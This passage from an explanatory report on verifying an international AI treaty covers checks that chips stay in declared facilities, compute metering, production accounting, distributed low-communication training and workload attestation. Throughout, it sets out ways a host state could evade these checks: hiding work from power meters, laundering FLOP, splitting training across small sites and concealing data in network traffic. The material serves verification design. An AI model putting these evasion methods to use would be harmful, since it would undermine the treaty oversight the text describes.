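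BIS can tolerate a backlog of chips that don't answer pings and investigate the customers with the most of them first, but a treaty could not tolerate such a backlog. If 2 per cent of a state's 100,000 chips were out of contact at any time for innocent reasons, that would be 2,000 chips, more than twice the about 800 unmonitored H100s that could reach the illustrative cap of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year. A treaty that used pings would have to set a deadline, perhaps a few days, after which the host must reconnect an unresponsive chip or show it to an inspector.

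## Checking that chips stay in a declared facility

An export check can pass a chip that is anywhere outside a forbidden country. A treaty built on declared facilities, the data centres a state has reported, needs a much narrower claim, such as "the 20,000 chips registered in hall A stayed in hall A throughout 2027". BIS may not mind if a chip moves from Johor to Penang, but for the treaty even a move across the road matters, because it takes the chip away from any cameras and meters that inspectors have installed in hall A. The treaty claim also covers every hour of the year, whereas BIS mainly wants to know whether a chip has ended up in the wrong place.

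### Microseconds instead of milliseconds

Suppose hall B is 1 km from hall A and has no monitoring. Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel 1 km, so moving a chip from A to B adds only 10 microseconds to the round trip. An unexplained delay of one millisecond hardly matters in many export checks, but it could hide a move of up to 150 km, or 100 km if the signal stayed in fibre.

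The timing used for export enforcement is far too coarse to check that a chip stays in a declared facility. Nvidia's optional location feature times messages to Nvidia's own servers, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* compares its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods in general at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. A better clock would not help, because the calculated upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark can never be smaller than the true distance. Timing from a landmark 50 km away could therefore never rule out hall B, so the landmark has to be in hall A or right beside it.

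With a landmark in hall A and 100 metres of cable to the chip, a signal takes 1 microsecond to travel there and back. If the chip were in hall B, the round trip would take 10 microseconds over ordinary fibre, but only 6.7 over a radio link, because radio signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. The verifier's uncertainty about how long the chip takes to answer must therefore be less than 6 microseconds. An owner who could make the chip answer 6 microseconds faster than the verifier thought possible could move it to hall B unnoticed.

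Ordinary attestation is much too slow and variable. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed 100 attestations of an Nvidia H200 together with its server's main processor. They took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds, even though the verifier ran on the same machine, with no network delay. That variation is about 3,000 times the 10 microseconds between the halls. The timing covers the whole process, including checking the evidence, so the chip's signature alone would take less time. The hardware fingerprint that Tee and Happel tested takes 2.9 seconds, and its running time would have to be predictable to about three parts in a million.

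Cryptographers have a way around slow signatures, called distance bounding, which leaves the signature out of the timed part:

1. The chip chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the landmark a hash of them, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The landmark sends one random bit. The chip compares it with its first secret bit and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The landmark times the reply.
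3. They repeat this with the other secret bits, perhaps 40 times in all.
4. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange, which the landmark can check at leisure.

A chip in hall B could reply in time only by guessing the landmark's bits before they arrived, and the chance of guessing 40 in a row is about one in a trillion. The method fails if the owner can extract the secret bits, because a small device in hall A could then reply in the chip's place. The method also needs a fast path to the chip. A GPU's replies normally pass through the server's main processor and network card, which can add tens of microseconds, so building-level timing would probably require new hardware.

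### Guarding the landmark

An on-site landmark shows only that the chips are close to the landmark. If the host state moved the landmark and the chips together to another building, every reply would still pass. The host could also tamper with the landmark's clock, for example by slowing it to a tenth of its proper speed so that it records 10 microseconds as 1. An export network can reduce this risk by keeping its landmarks in friendly countries, but a treaty has to put them inside the host's own buildings.

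The host has reason to worry too, because a foreign computer connected to its chips might contain a hidden transmitter or collect information from the network. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem for other monitoring devices, such as power meters, and want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly and restrict what they can do.

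The verifier could bring ten identical landmark units and let the host choose one to install and several to take apart. A verifier who had doctored some of the units would risk being caught. Both sides would seal the installed unit, fix it to the building and point their own cameras at it, and neither could open it alone. The landmark would sign its reports but not encrypt them, so the host could read everything that left the site.

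### From the first count to the last chip

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty with detailed rules for keeping track of chips. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Its numbers are explicitly guesses, but they are a useful starting point. Adding timed checks to its rules would give a procedure like this:

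1. **Initial count.** The state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the chips' location, type, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Inspectors open a random sample of servers and have the chips sign random numbers, which links each key to a physical chip.
2. **Installation.** Both sides install and seal the landmarks, then record each chip's normal response time.
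3. **Random challenges.** The landmarks challenge every chip several times a day at unpredictable times. Moving a server to another building, restarting it, doing useful work and returning it between challenges would be very difficult.
4. **Transfers.** The state gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, waits for approval and lets inspectors watch.
5. **Repairs, spares and retired chips.** Spares stay in a sealed store. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty body has certified its destruction.
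6. **Silent chips.** If a chip misses several challenges, the operator has to show it to an inspector.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds a requirement that chips stay at a site for a minimum time after they arrive. Without it, an operator who could not produce a chip could always say it had just been moved elsewhere.

The rule on broken chips closes an easy loophole. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a state with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. If it could write them off without proof, it could collect 900 working chips in two years by falsely reporting failures, more than the 800 or so H100s that could reach the illustrative cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Baker suggests that, instead of having inspectors watch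 the destruction, a treaty could require broken chips to be stored beforehand for long enough to become unusable or obsolete.

Chips that go out of contact are easier to deal with at a declared facility than in an export system because an inspector can go to the rack and check. The verifier also needs a running total of absences, since a state could remove different chips in turn. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). If each of the 450 repairs took ten days, they would add up to only 4,500 chip-days a year. But if 2 per cent of the 100,000 chips were always out of contact, the total would be 730,000 chip-days a year, enough for two forbidden training runs. The verifier should therefore raise an alarm when the total reaches a small fraction of 290,000 chip-days, or as soon as a whole row of chips goes out of contact at once.

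The register alone would leave much larger gaps. The draft requires an update every 90 days. In that time, about 3,200 missing H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 320 could reach the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What a clean result leaves open

If every registered chip answers every challenge in time, the verifier has good evidence that the registered keys were close to the landmark at those moments. A decoy in hall A with a copied key would also pass, so inspectors still need to open some servers. The challenges would not reveal unregistered chips or a user controlling the chips from another country.

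The checks also cannot prove that a chip was present between challenges. The verifier can infer it from the time needed to move a server, but the inference weakens as the interval between challenges grows. IAPS points out that a sudden change in a chip's usual delay may mean that someone has moved the chip, or only that the network connection has changed. At a precision of 10 microseconds, replacing a cable or a network switch could trigger false alarms for hundreds of chips, so operators would have to announce such work in advance.

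### Offline and military sites

An export ping doesn't work at a site with no internet connection, but an on-site landmark may still work there. The landmark can challenge the chips over a local cable and store the signed results until an inspector collects them. It could also send the results out through a one-way link, hardware that lets data leave but not enter. A delay in getting the results is less of a problem if it is shorter than the time any missing chips would need to complete a forbidden training run.

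Checking chips at military sites is harder because the host may refuse both the foreign equipment and a list of where its chips are. The draft treaty would let sensitive facilities give foreign inspectors less physical access and use more automated monitoring instead. This may suit a host that worries about what inspectors might see, but not one that worries about foreign electronics.

States have agreed to disclose very sensitive locations before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. A host could reveal even less about its chips by giving the verifier a hash of each entry in the register, computed with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the contents. Inspectors would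 pick a few hashes, and the host would disclose only those entries. The host could not change an entry after handing over its hash, because the two would no longer match. The verifier would still learn how many chips the site had, which some armed forces might refuse to disclose.

Inspectors could also watch the exits. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving the site, but could not enter the factories. They could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a relevant missile. A GPU fits in a rucksack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries. They would also need an initial count of the chips inside.

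If a host refuses all of these measures, the treaty should count the site's chips as unmonitored. An exempt military site with 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. Periodic audits of such sites may be enough for BIS, but a few exemptions this large would make a low treaty cap ineffective.

### Seals, cameras, inspections and power meters

Timing is precise enough if a verifier can install and guard a landmark in hall A, but a verifier with that access can also install cameras and seals there, which makes timing much less necessary. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to the draft treaty's commentary.

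*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers those seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Each has its own identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it. A seal on a server still works when the server is switched off, in storage or on a lorry, and its chips cannot answer a ping. But every repair breaks the seal, so a busy data centre would need an inspector nearby to replace seals.

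Cameras can monitor many servers and exits continuously. Avellar recommends placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. Avellar also describes a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement across an invisible boundary. To fool it, someone would have to falsify the video and the laser readings at the same time. But neither device can show whether a server leaving for repair still contains its GPUs, and a military host may object to any camera.

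Serial-number inspections link the register to real hardware, but the Supermicro case showed how easily people can move the stickers. Avellar therefore suggests using serial numbers for screening and then turning on selected chips for cryptographic attestation. Avellar also proposes ordering an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This suits export controls but not a declared facility, because the owner would have time to fetch the chip from another building. A much shorter deadline would not solve the problem, because removing a GPU from its server can take longer than driving it 1 km.

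Power meters are best at confirming that a hall is switched off and poor at detecting a few missing chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so removing 800 of them from a hall of 100,000 would reduce maximum demand by 560 kilowatts. That is only 0.8 per cent, less than demand can vary as jobs start and finish. The operator could also hide the reduction by running electric heaters in place of the missing chips.

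| Method | What it can establish | Works with the chip switched off | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Nobody has opened the server or store | Yes | Spares, transport and chips that must stay off |
| Camera | Nobody has carried equipment out unseen | Yes | Continuous watch over racks and exits |
| Serial-number inspection | The labelled hardware is there during the visit | Yes, but attestation needs power | Initial count and random checks |
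| Power meter | The hall is using about as much electricity as expected | Only shows that demand is low | Confirming a shutdown |
| On-site timing | Registered keys are answering from nearby | No | Frequent checks on running chips |

The nuclear record supports monitoring the site physically. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. States that cheated generally used secret facilities instead. This suggests that monitoring can make a declared site an unattractive place to cheat, though it does not prove that the seals and cameras would have caught a diversion. Monitoring that relies on visits alone is easier to interrupt. The United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, a later nuclear arms treaty, during the COVID-19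 pandemic, although the IAEA continued its own.

Timing would still be useful for checking thousands of running chips between visits. An official with an export-grade mechanism could keep its basic protocol of signed, timed replies. But the existing landmarks would be too far away and their timing too coarse. A rival state also could not accept landmarks that only Nvidia or BIS controlled.

Seals, cameras and inspections are also available sooner than secure on-chip mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical tracking was already technically feasible, while secure on-chip location checks were at least two years away. A year later, the draft treaty's commentary reported no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms, with an estimate of two to five years still to go. States that wanted an agreement before then would have to let inspectors into the declared facilities.

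## Adding up compute across chips and sites

If the checks described so far have all worked, and a verifier has an accurate list of a state's chips and the building each one is in, that would answer most of BIS's questions. But verifying a treaty that caps training also requires knowing how much computation the chips have done, which can't be determined from their locations.

### Chips, capacity and operations

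A verifier has to keep three quantities apart:

- The number of chips held. This means little by itself, because chips differ in speed. By the figures that Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses, 49 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips have about the same capacity as 16 H100s.
- The capacity installed, which is the speed at which the chips could work. BIS measures it in TPP. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.
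- The operations performed, measured in FLOP.

The last of these follows from the other two only if the verifier also knows how hard and how long the chips worked:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Take BIS's remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP, which is the capacity of about 758 H100s. If they run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform

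758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the same chips spend the 90 days idle at the same addresses, they perform none, although their TPP is still 12 million.

The draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets three limits in FLOP. The table shows how quickly 758 H100s would reach those limits and the thresholds in two existing laws.

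| Threshold | What it triggers | Time for 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve the training run | 9 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban on training new models | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: safety evaluations | Just over a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | Over 10 years |

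A Chinese company that rented just under BIS's threshold could therefore break the draft treaty's main ban in six weeks. BIS may have good reasons to leave such customers alone, but a treaty body enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could not do so. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that figure as a global cap when it was roughly the scale of ChatGPT.

The bit length of the numbers also affects the count. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. With 8-bit operations, its TPP stays the same but it performs about twice as many FLOP in the same time, so the 758 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days. The draft treaty therefore counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

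### How precise a meter would have to be

A state's permitted work can add up to far more compute than the draft treaty's limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, over a thousand times that limit, and most of those operations might go to answering users' questions. A verifier therefore learns little from the total. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden training run.

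A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.03 per cent of what those 100,000 chips could do in a year at full speed, and a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.3 per cent. A meter with an error larger than that share could miss a whole forbidden run.

### Counters on the chip

The most direct method is to have each chip count its own operations. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. But Ansari points out that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so an owner who controlled the firmware might be able to falsify the totals. Ansari would use the counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and judges that secure metering still needs research and development. There is no working prototype, so nobody can say whether secure metering would meet the 0.03 per cent standard.

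Even accurate counters on every chip would not show how much compute went into one model. Suppose chip A performs three units of work and passes the result to chips B and C, which each add one unit. If B and C each report all the work that went into their results, they report four units each. Adding those reports counts A's work twice and gives eight units, when the true total is five.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a way to avoid double counting using FlexHEG, a design that gives each AI chip a secure processor and an enclosure. Each secure processor would attach a receipt to its results recording where the operations that produced them took place, so that the next processor could avoid counting those operations again.

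An operator might try to evade the count by dividing one large training run into several that look unrelated. It could save the half-trained model at the end of each part and feed it into the next as if it were ordinary outside data, which would restart the count at zero. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this FLOP "laundering". To expose it, the chips would log the amount of all outside data and a hash of it. The log would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources, but it would be only as trustworthy as the chip that keeps it.

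### Power meters

A power meter on the cable avoids that problem because it does not depend on the chip's firmware. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that such sensors could make existing chips verifiable. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work an operator could hide from a power meter.

The basic difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to use a lot of energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, while 8-bit arithmetic on zeros took 0.79, so the same electricity could power about 25 times as many of the 8-bit operations. Even with 16-bit numbers alone, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the values in the calculation.

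An operator can exploit this by running the declared job with cheap values and spending the saved energy on hidden work. The energy available limits the hidden work to

h × (r₁ − r₀) / r + b

where h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, r is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over, which limits it to

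(1 − h) × g

where g is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. Both limits are fractions of the 16-bit operations that the chip could perform in the whole period.

If the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, r is 0.51 picojoules, b is 0.26 and g is 2. In the worst case, the declared job uses 42 per cent of the chip and both formulas give 1.16. The meter then cannot rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could have performed at 16 bits if it had run nothing else.

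This is an upper bound that real attacks may not reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an attack in which cheating runs drew the same energy as honest ones while using up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity for hidden work. Both figures assume 8-bit hidden work, which the team considers unsuitable for the main training of a leading model. With 16-bit hidden work, the upper bound falls to 0.66.

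The verifier can lower the bound much further, to 0.059, only if it reruns the declared job on its own hardware and observes the monitored chip's clock speed. No usable method for observing the clock speed exists yet. The verifier must also assume that the hidden work resembles one of two calculations the team tested, and that the chip was never in its coldest idle state.

Even 5.9 per cent is more than 180 times the 0.03 per cent that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require for 100,000 H100s. The comparison is rough because the team tested only A100s and offers no formula for a whole data centre. The team also read the energy from the chip's own sensor, whereas a meter on the cable would include cooling and power-conversion losses, making the result less certain. Power readings can therefore support other evidence but cannot serve as the main count under a low cap.

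### Network traffic

Devices that intercept traffic between chips could also work with existing hardware, but traffic volume is a poor measure of compute because a chip can do a great deal of arithmetic between messages. Rahman calculates that a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP could use less than 40 megabits a second at each site, which is below the average American household's download or upload speed. The contents of the traffic might reveal more, but Baker and colleagues list confirming a declared job from those contents as an unsolved research problem.

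None of these meters is yet good enough for a treaty with a low cap. Until one is, a cautious verifier would have to assume that any chip whose work it cannot account for has been training a forbidden model at full speed. It would therefore need to know how many such chips there could be.

### Chips missing from the register

A location check covers only the chips that someone has registered. A treaty needs an upper limit on all of a state's chips, including those that predate the agreement, those that smugglers brought in, and those that never passed through the American supply chain. Production accounting could supply one:

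unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow new chips from the factories that make the processors and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared facility. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Much of this depends on TSMC, but Taiwan might not be able to sign the treaty. The draft treaty's commentary points to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

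Huawei's chips are a harder case because chips that a Chinese company makes and sells in China would not have an export-grade mechanism. China would have to let foreign monitors count the chips its factories make, and the United States would presumably have to do the same.

Production monitoring also comes too late for chips already in use. To find those, states could search sales records, question technicians and look for large data centres. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents should be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably would be too. It is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 would be to find, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A site with 758 H100s could therefore escape notice. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make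 the chips.

Even good records would leave a large gap. If production accounts covering ten million H100s were wrong by 1 per cent, 100,000 chips could be unaccounted for, about 130 times the 758 in the earlier example. Together, those 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

Ten million chips is a realistic number, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. To leave fewer than 758 of ten million chips unexplained, the accounts could miss no more than about one chip in 13,000. The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments suggests that ordinary trade statistics are far less accurate than this.

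### What random checks can find

Inspectors can test the records by checking a random sample of chips, using the same arithmetic as for altered chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, 299 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 299 are present is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent. The same number of checks works about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000.

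Sampling can therefore catch careless or large-scale cheating with few checks, but finding a small shortfall takes many more. If 758 chips were missing from a list of ten million, inspectors would need about 39,500 checks for the same 95 per cent chance of detection. At 20 minutes a check, 30 inspectors could finish in about three months, which major powers could afford. Attestation could limit the physical checks to chips that failed to reply or whose keys the verifier doubted. This is probably the most useful contribution an export-grade mechanism could make to the count.

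Inspectors should draw serial numbers from the manufacturers' production records and ask the state to show them each chip, or proof of its export or destruction. If they relied on the state's own register, and the state had left 100,000 chips off it, they could examine every chip on the register and still find nothing wrong. Checking against production records would expose the undeclared chips, but not the output of a secret factory, which would appear on neither list.

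### One training run at many sites

A few hundred missing chips would matter less if they had to be in one building to train a model together. In ordinary training, the chips share their corrections to the model after every step, which requires links of 400 gigabits a second or more. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less contact:

1. Each site receives a copy of the model.
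2. It trains the copy on its own data for a number of steps, H, without contacting the other sites.
3. It sends a coordinator the difference between the old weights and its new ones.
4. The coordinator averages the differences, uses the average to update the shared model and sends the result back to every site.

This divides the traffic by H, and compressing the messages reduces it further. The sites lose some efficiency because their copies of the model diverge between updates.

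Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modelled what an evader could do with sites no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the largest size the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The model allows two years for training and assumes connections of 100 megabits a second, similar to home broadband.

| Training compute | Sites | Chips at each site | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million |
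| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s (a related chip with more memory) | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion |

The evidence is much stronger for the first row than for the last. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. It spent 94.5 per cent of its time computing rather than waiting for messages, and the model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, an older model of similar size. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about twice as much compute. But Rahman's main efficiency estimates are based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need over 2,000 copies.

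Splitting a run across small sites also lowers the model's quality. The sites cannot hold a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁵ FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one that took 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralised computing, is more cautious and finds the results promising mainly for models with a few billion weights, though Covenant-72B is already well beyond that size. The survey also says that nobody has clearly measured how costs grow with scale, which is still true.

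Large companies have a different reason to split training, since one site may not be able to get enough electricity. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked data centres of about a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Sites that large are hard to hide, so the main problem for a treaty verifier would be adding up the compute used across them, even if each site's reported run was below the cap.

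Closing one site may not stop a training run split across several. Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team let the coordinator continue once a minimum number of sites had replied. When the team simulated hardware failures among 2.4 million chips, dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. The team designed the method to cope with broken hardware, but it would work equally well if inspectors seized a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at once.

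A limit on each site's speed is easy to evade by adding sites. BIS's rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. But officials would first have to discover the link, and encrypted traffic at household internet speeds is easy to disguise. Rahman proposed also limiting each unmonitored site's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft treaty now includes such a limit. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The limit would not affect the two-site run, because 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes.

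A treaty could instead limit the total number of unmonitored chips in each state, across all sites. With a full check once a year, the limit would be about 800 H100s under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 80 under the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴. Eighty H100s is equivalent to five sites of the size that the draft leaves unmonitored. A register of millions of chips would probably miss more than 80.

The draft treaty combines counting with a ban on research into better training methods, and its commentary describes the 16-chip exemption as plausibly safe only with that ban. Rahman adds rewards for whistleblowers, which would be most useful against the larger split runs. An evader with 625 sites would need people to buy, install and repair hardware at all of them, and any of those people could report it, while a run at two sites might need only a handful of loyal staff.

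## Checking what was computed and for whom

Even an exact total of a state's FLOP would not show what the chips were used for, because a year of answering users' questions and a year of training a banned model could produce the same total. An agreement that allows inference but bans training therefore needs a check on the workload itself. The check would start from a declaration, for example that the 10,000 chips at site A were used in 2027 only to run one named model for the public.

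The verifier has to check what was computed, and for whom, without seeing the model's weights, the training data or the users' questions, because a host that feared losing its secrets would not sign the treaty. Hashes make this possible, as they would for a secret register of chips. While the cluster is running, the host gives the verifier a hash, called a commitment, of each important file. Later, a checker that both sides trust can check that each file matches its hash.

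Following Baker and colleagues, a full test has to answer three questions:

- Did the declared code and data really produce the declared model and its answers?
- Does the model have the properties the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test?
- Does the declared work account for everything the data centre did?

The last question is the hardest, since a host can tell the truth about every declared job and still leave one out.

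### Attesting to the running program

Attestation in today's Nvidia GPUs covers the firmware and the driver. To check a workload, it would have to extend to the program that uses the GPU. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe how confidential computing could do this:

1. The host and the verifier both read the program that the host wants to run. The host can keep some parts secret, such as a training algorithm, and supply only their hashes. The verifier can still have agreed tests run on those parts.
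2. The server loads the program into protected memory that its operator cannot read or change, and the hardware signs a report containing the program's hash.
3. The verifier compares this hash with that of the approved program.
4. The system also commits to the program's inputs and outputs, so the host cannot later claim to have used a different model or different data.

The chip has to supply signed firmware, protected memory and a key that nobody has copied. Nvidia's recent chips have versions of all three, so Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout. O'Gara and colleagues hope similar reports could eventually cover the data and training techniques a developer used. Using this for treaties is still a proposal, though. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with strong hacking skills might find flaws in confidential computing, and that physical access to the hardware would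 make an attack easier.

Even on sound hardware, a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. A program that serves users might fetch more code once it is running, or contain a disguised training routine. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, since even with trustworthy system software, engineers need a way to establish which job is running, and where its model and data are, when the operator is trying to hide both.

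Attestation also shows that an approved program ran, but not that no other program did. The host could pass a check and then restart the chips with other software. Harack and colleagues suggest making the hardware answer signed challenges every few seconds, which would leave little time for a swap. But each answer would have to describe the program running at that moment, which today's start-up checks do not do.

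### Training records and partial re-runs

Yonadav Shavit proposed a different kind of evidence in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its title from a Google DeepMind language model. Training changes a model's weights gradually, so it produces a long series of intermediate versions. Each version follows from the one before by a calculation that someone else can repeat. Shavit's scheme works roughly like this:

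1. From time to time, firmware on the chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The host keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the data in the order of use, and the intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors collect hashes from a random sample of chips, and the host has to show which declared run each one came from.
4. The verifier picks a few short stretches of those runs and repeats them. If the calculation leads from one saved version to the next, the record is probably genuine.

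Later work extends the idea from training runs to everything a data centre does, including inference. Re-running a sample of the computations is enough to catch widespread falsification, just as inspecting a sample of chips is enough to find widespread tampering.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips round their results, and the rounding can depend on the order in which thousands of arithmetic units finish. Two runs may therefore differ in the last digits even when the host is honest. If the verifier accepts small differences, the host could hide some information in them. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the host would also have to record the random numbers.

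A dishonest host might also design code or data to make a false record pass. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on tests for such tricks and on a way to estimate how fast a given cluster could have done a given job. A host could easily exploit the lack of such an estimate. If chips could reach 40 per cent utilisation on a job but the host declared only 36 per cent, every re-run would match the record, and the host would have a tenth of the chips' time to spare.

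Shavit's snapshots could expose work done in that spare time, because a sampled chip might hold a hash that matches no declared run. But today's GPUs do not keep such snapshots, and a host that could alter the firmware would leave out the incriminating ones. If the records come only from the host, the host can also omit runs from them.

An alternative to re-running is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. But Kimpson and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a "hollow" model could pass such proofs for inference with little computation. They also point out that a related family of proofs shows only that at least the declared work was done, which again leaves room for undeclared work.

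### Comparing network traffic with the declaration

A verifier could instead monitor what leaves the cluster, since a secretly trained model is of limited use if nobody can get it out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting monitoring devices on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The devices would hash everything that passes and send the hashes to the verifier, while the host stored the data. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the host would send the matching data to a trusted cluster, which would run the declared model on the recorded questions and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the host had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

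The host might try to hide a stolen or secretly trained model in ordinary traffic, for instance by varying the timing of messages or filling unused header fields. The proposed devices would even out the timing and rewrite those fields. They would not have to close every leak, because a large model takes a long time to send over a slow channel. The 400-billion-weight model described at the start fills about 800 gigabytes, which would take 74 days to send at a megabit a second and about 200 years at a kilobit a second. A short list of research findings could still get through at either speed.

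This method needs nothing from the AI chip, so it would work with chips from Nvidia, Huawei or any other maker. It is only a design, and it does not detect the hidden training itself. Cankaya and colleagues assume someone is guarding the site, because otherwise an employee could carry the model out on a disk. If the host kept the model inside and used it to answer the public, the recorded answers would not match those of the declared model.

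Messages between chips would reveal more, but recording them requires devices inside the cluster, and using those messages to confirm a declared job is still an unsolved problem. An intelligence agency listening from outside would learn very little. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the distinctive traffic stays on the internal network, and the host can disguise or eliminate the modest traffic that leaves it.

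Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the traffic rather than interpreting it. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers but not the updates that a large training run requires. They believe this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit would have to be very low, because Rahman calculates that a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP could use less than 40 megabits a second at each site.

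### Telling training from inference by its pattern

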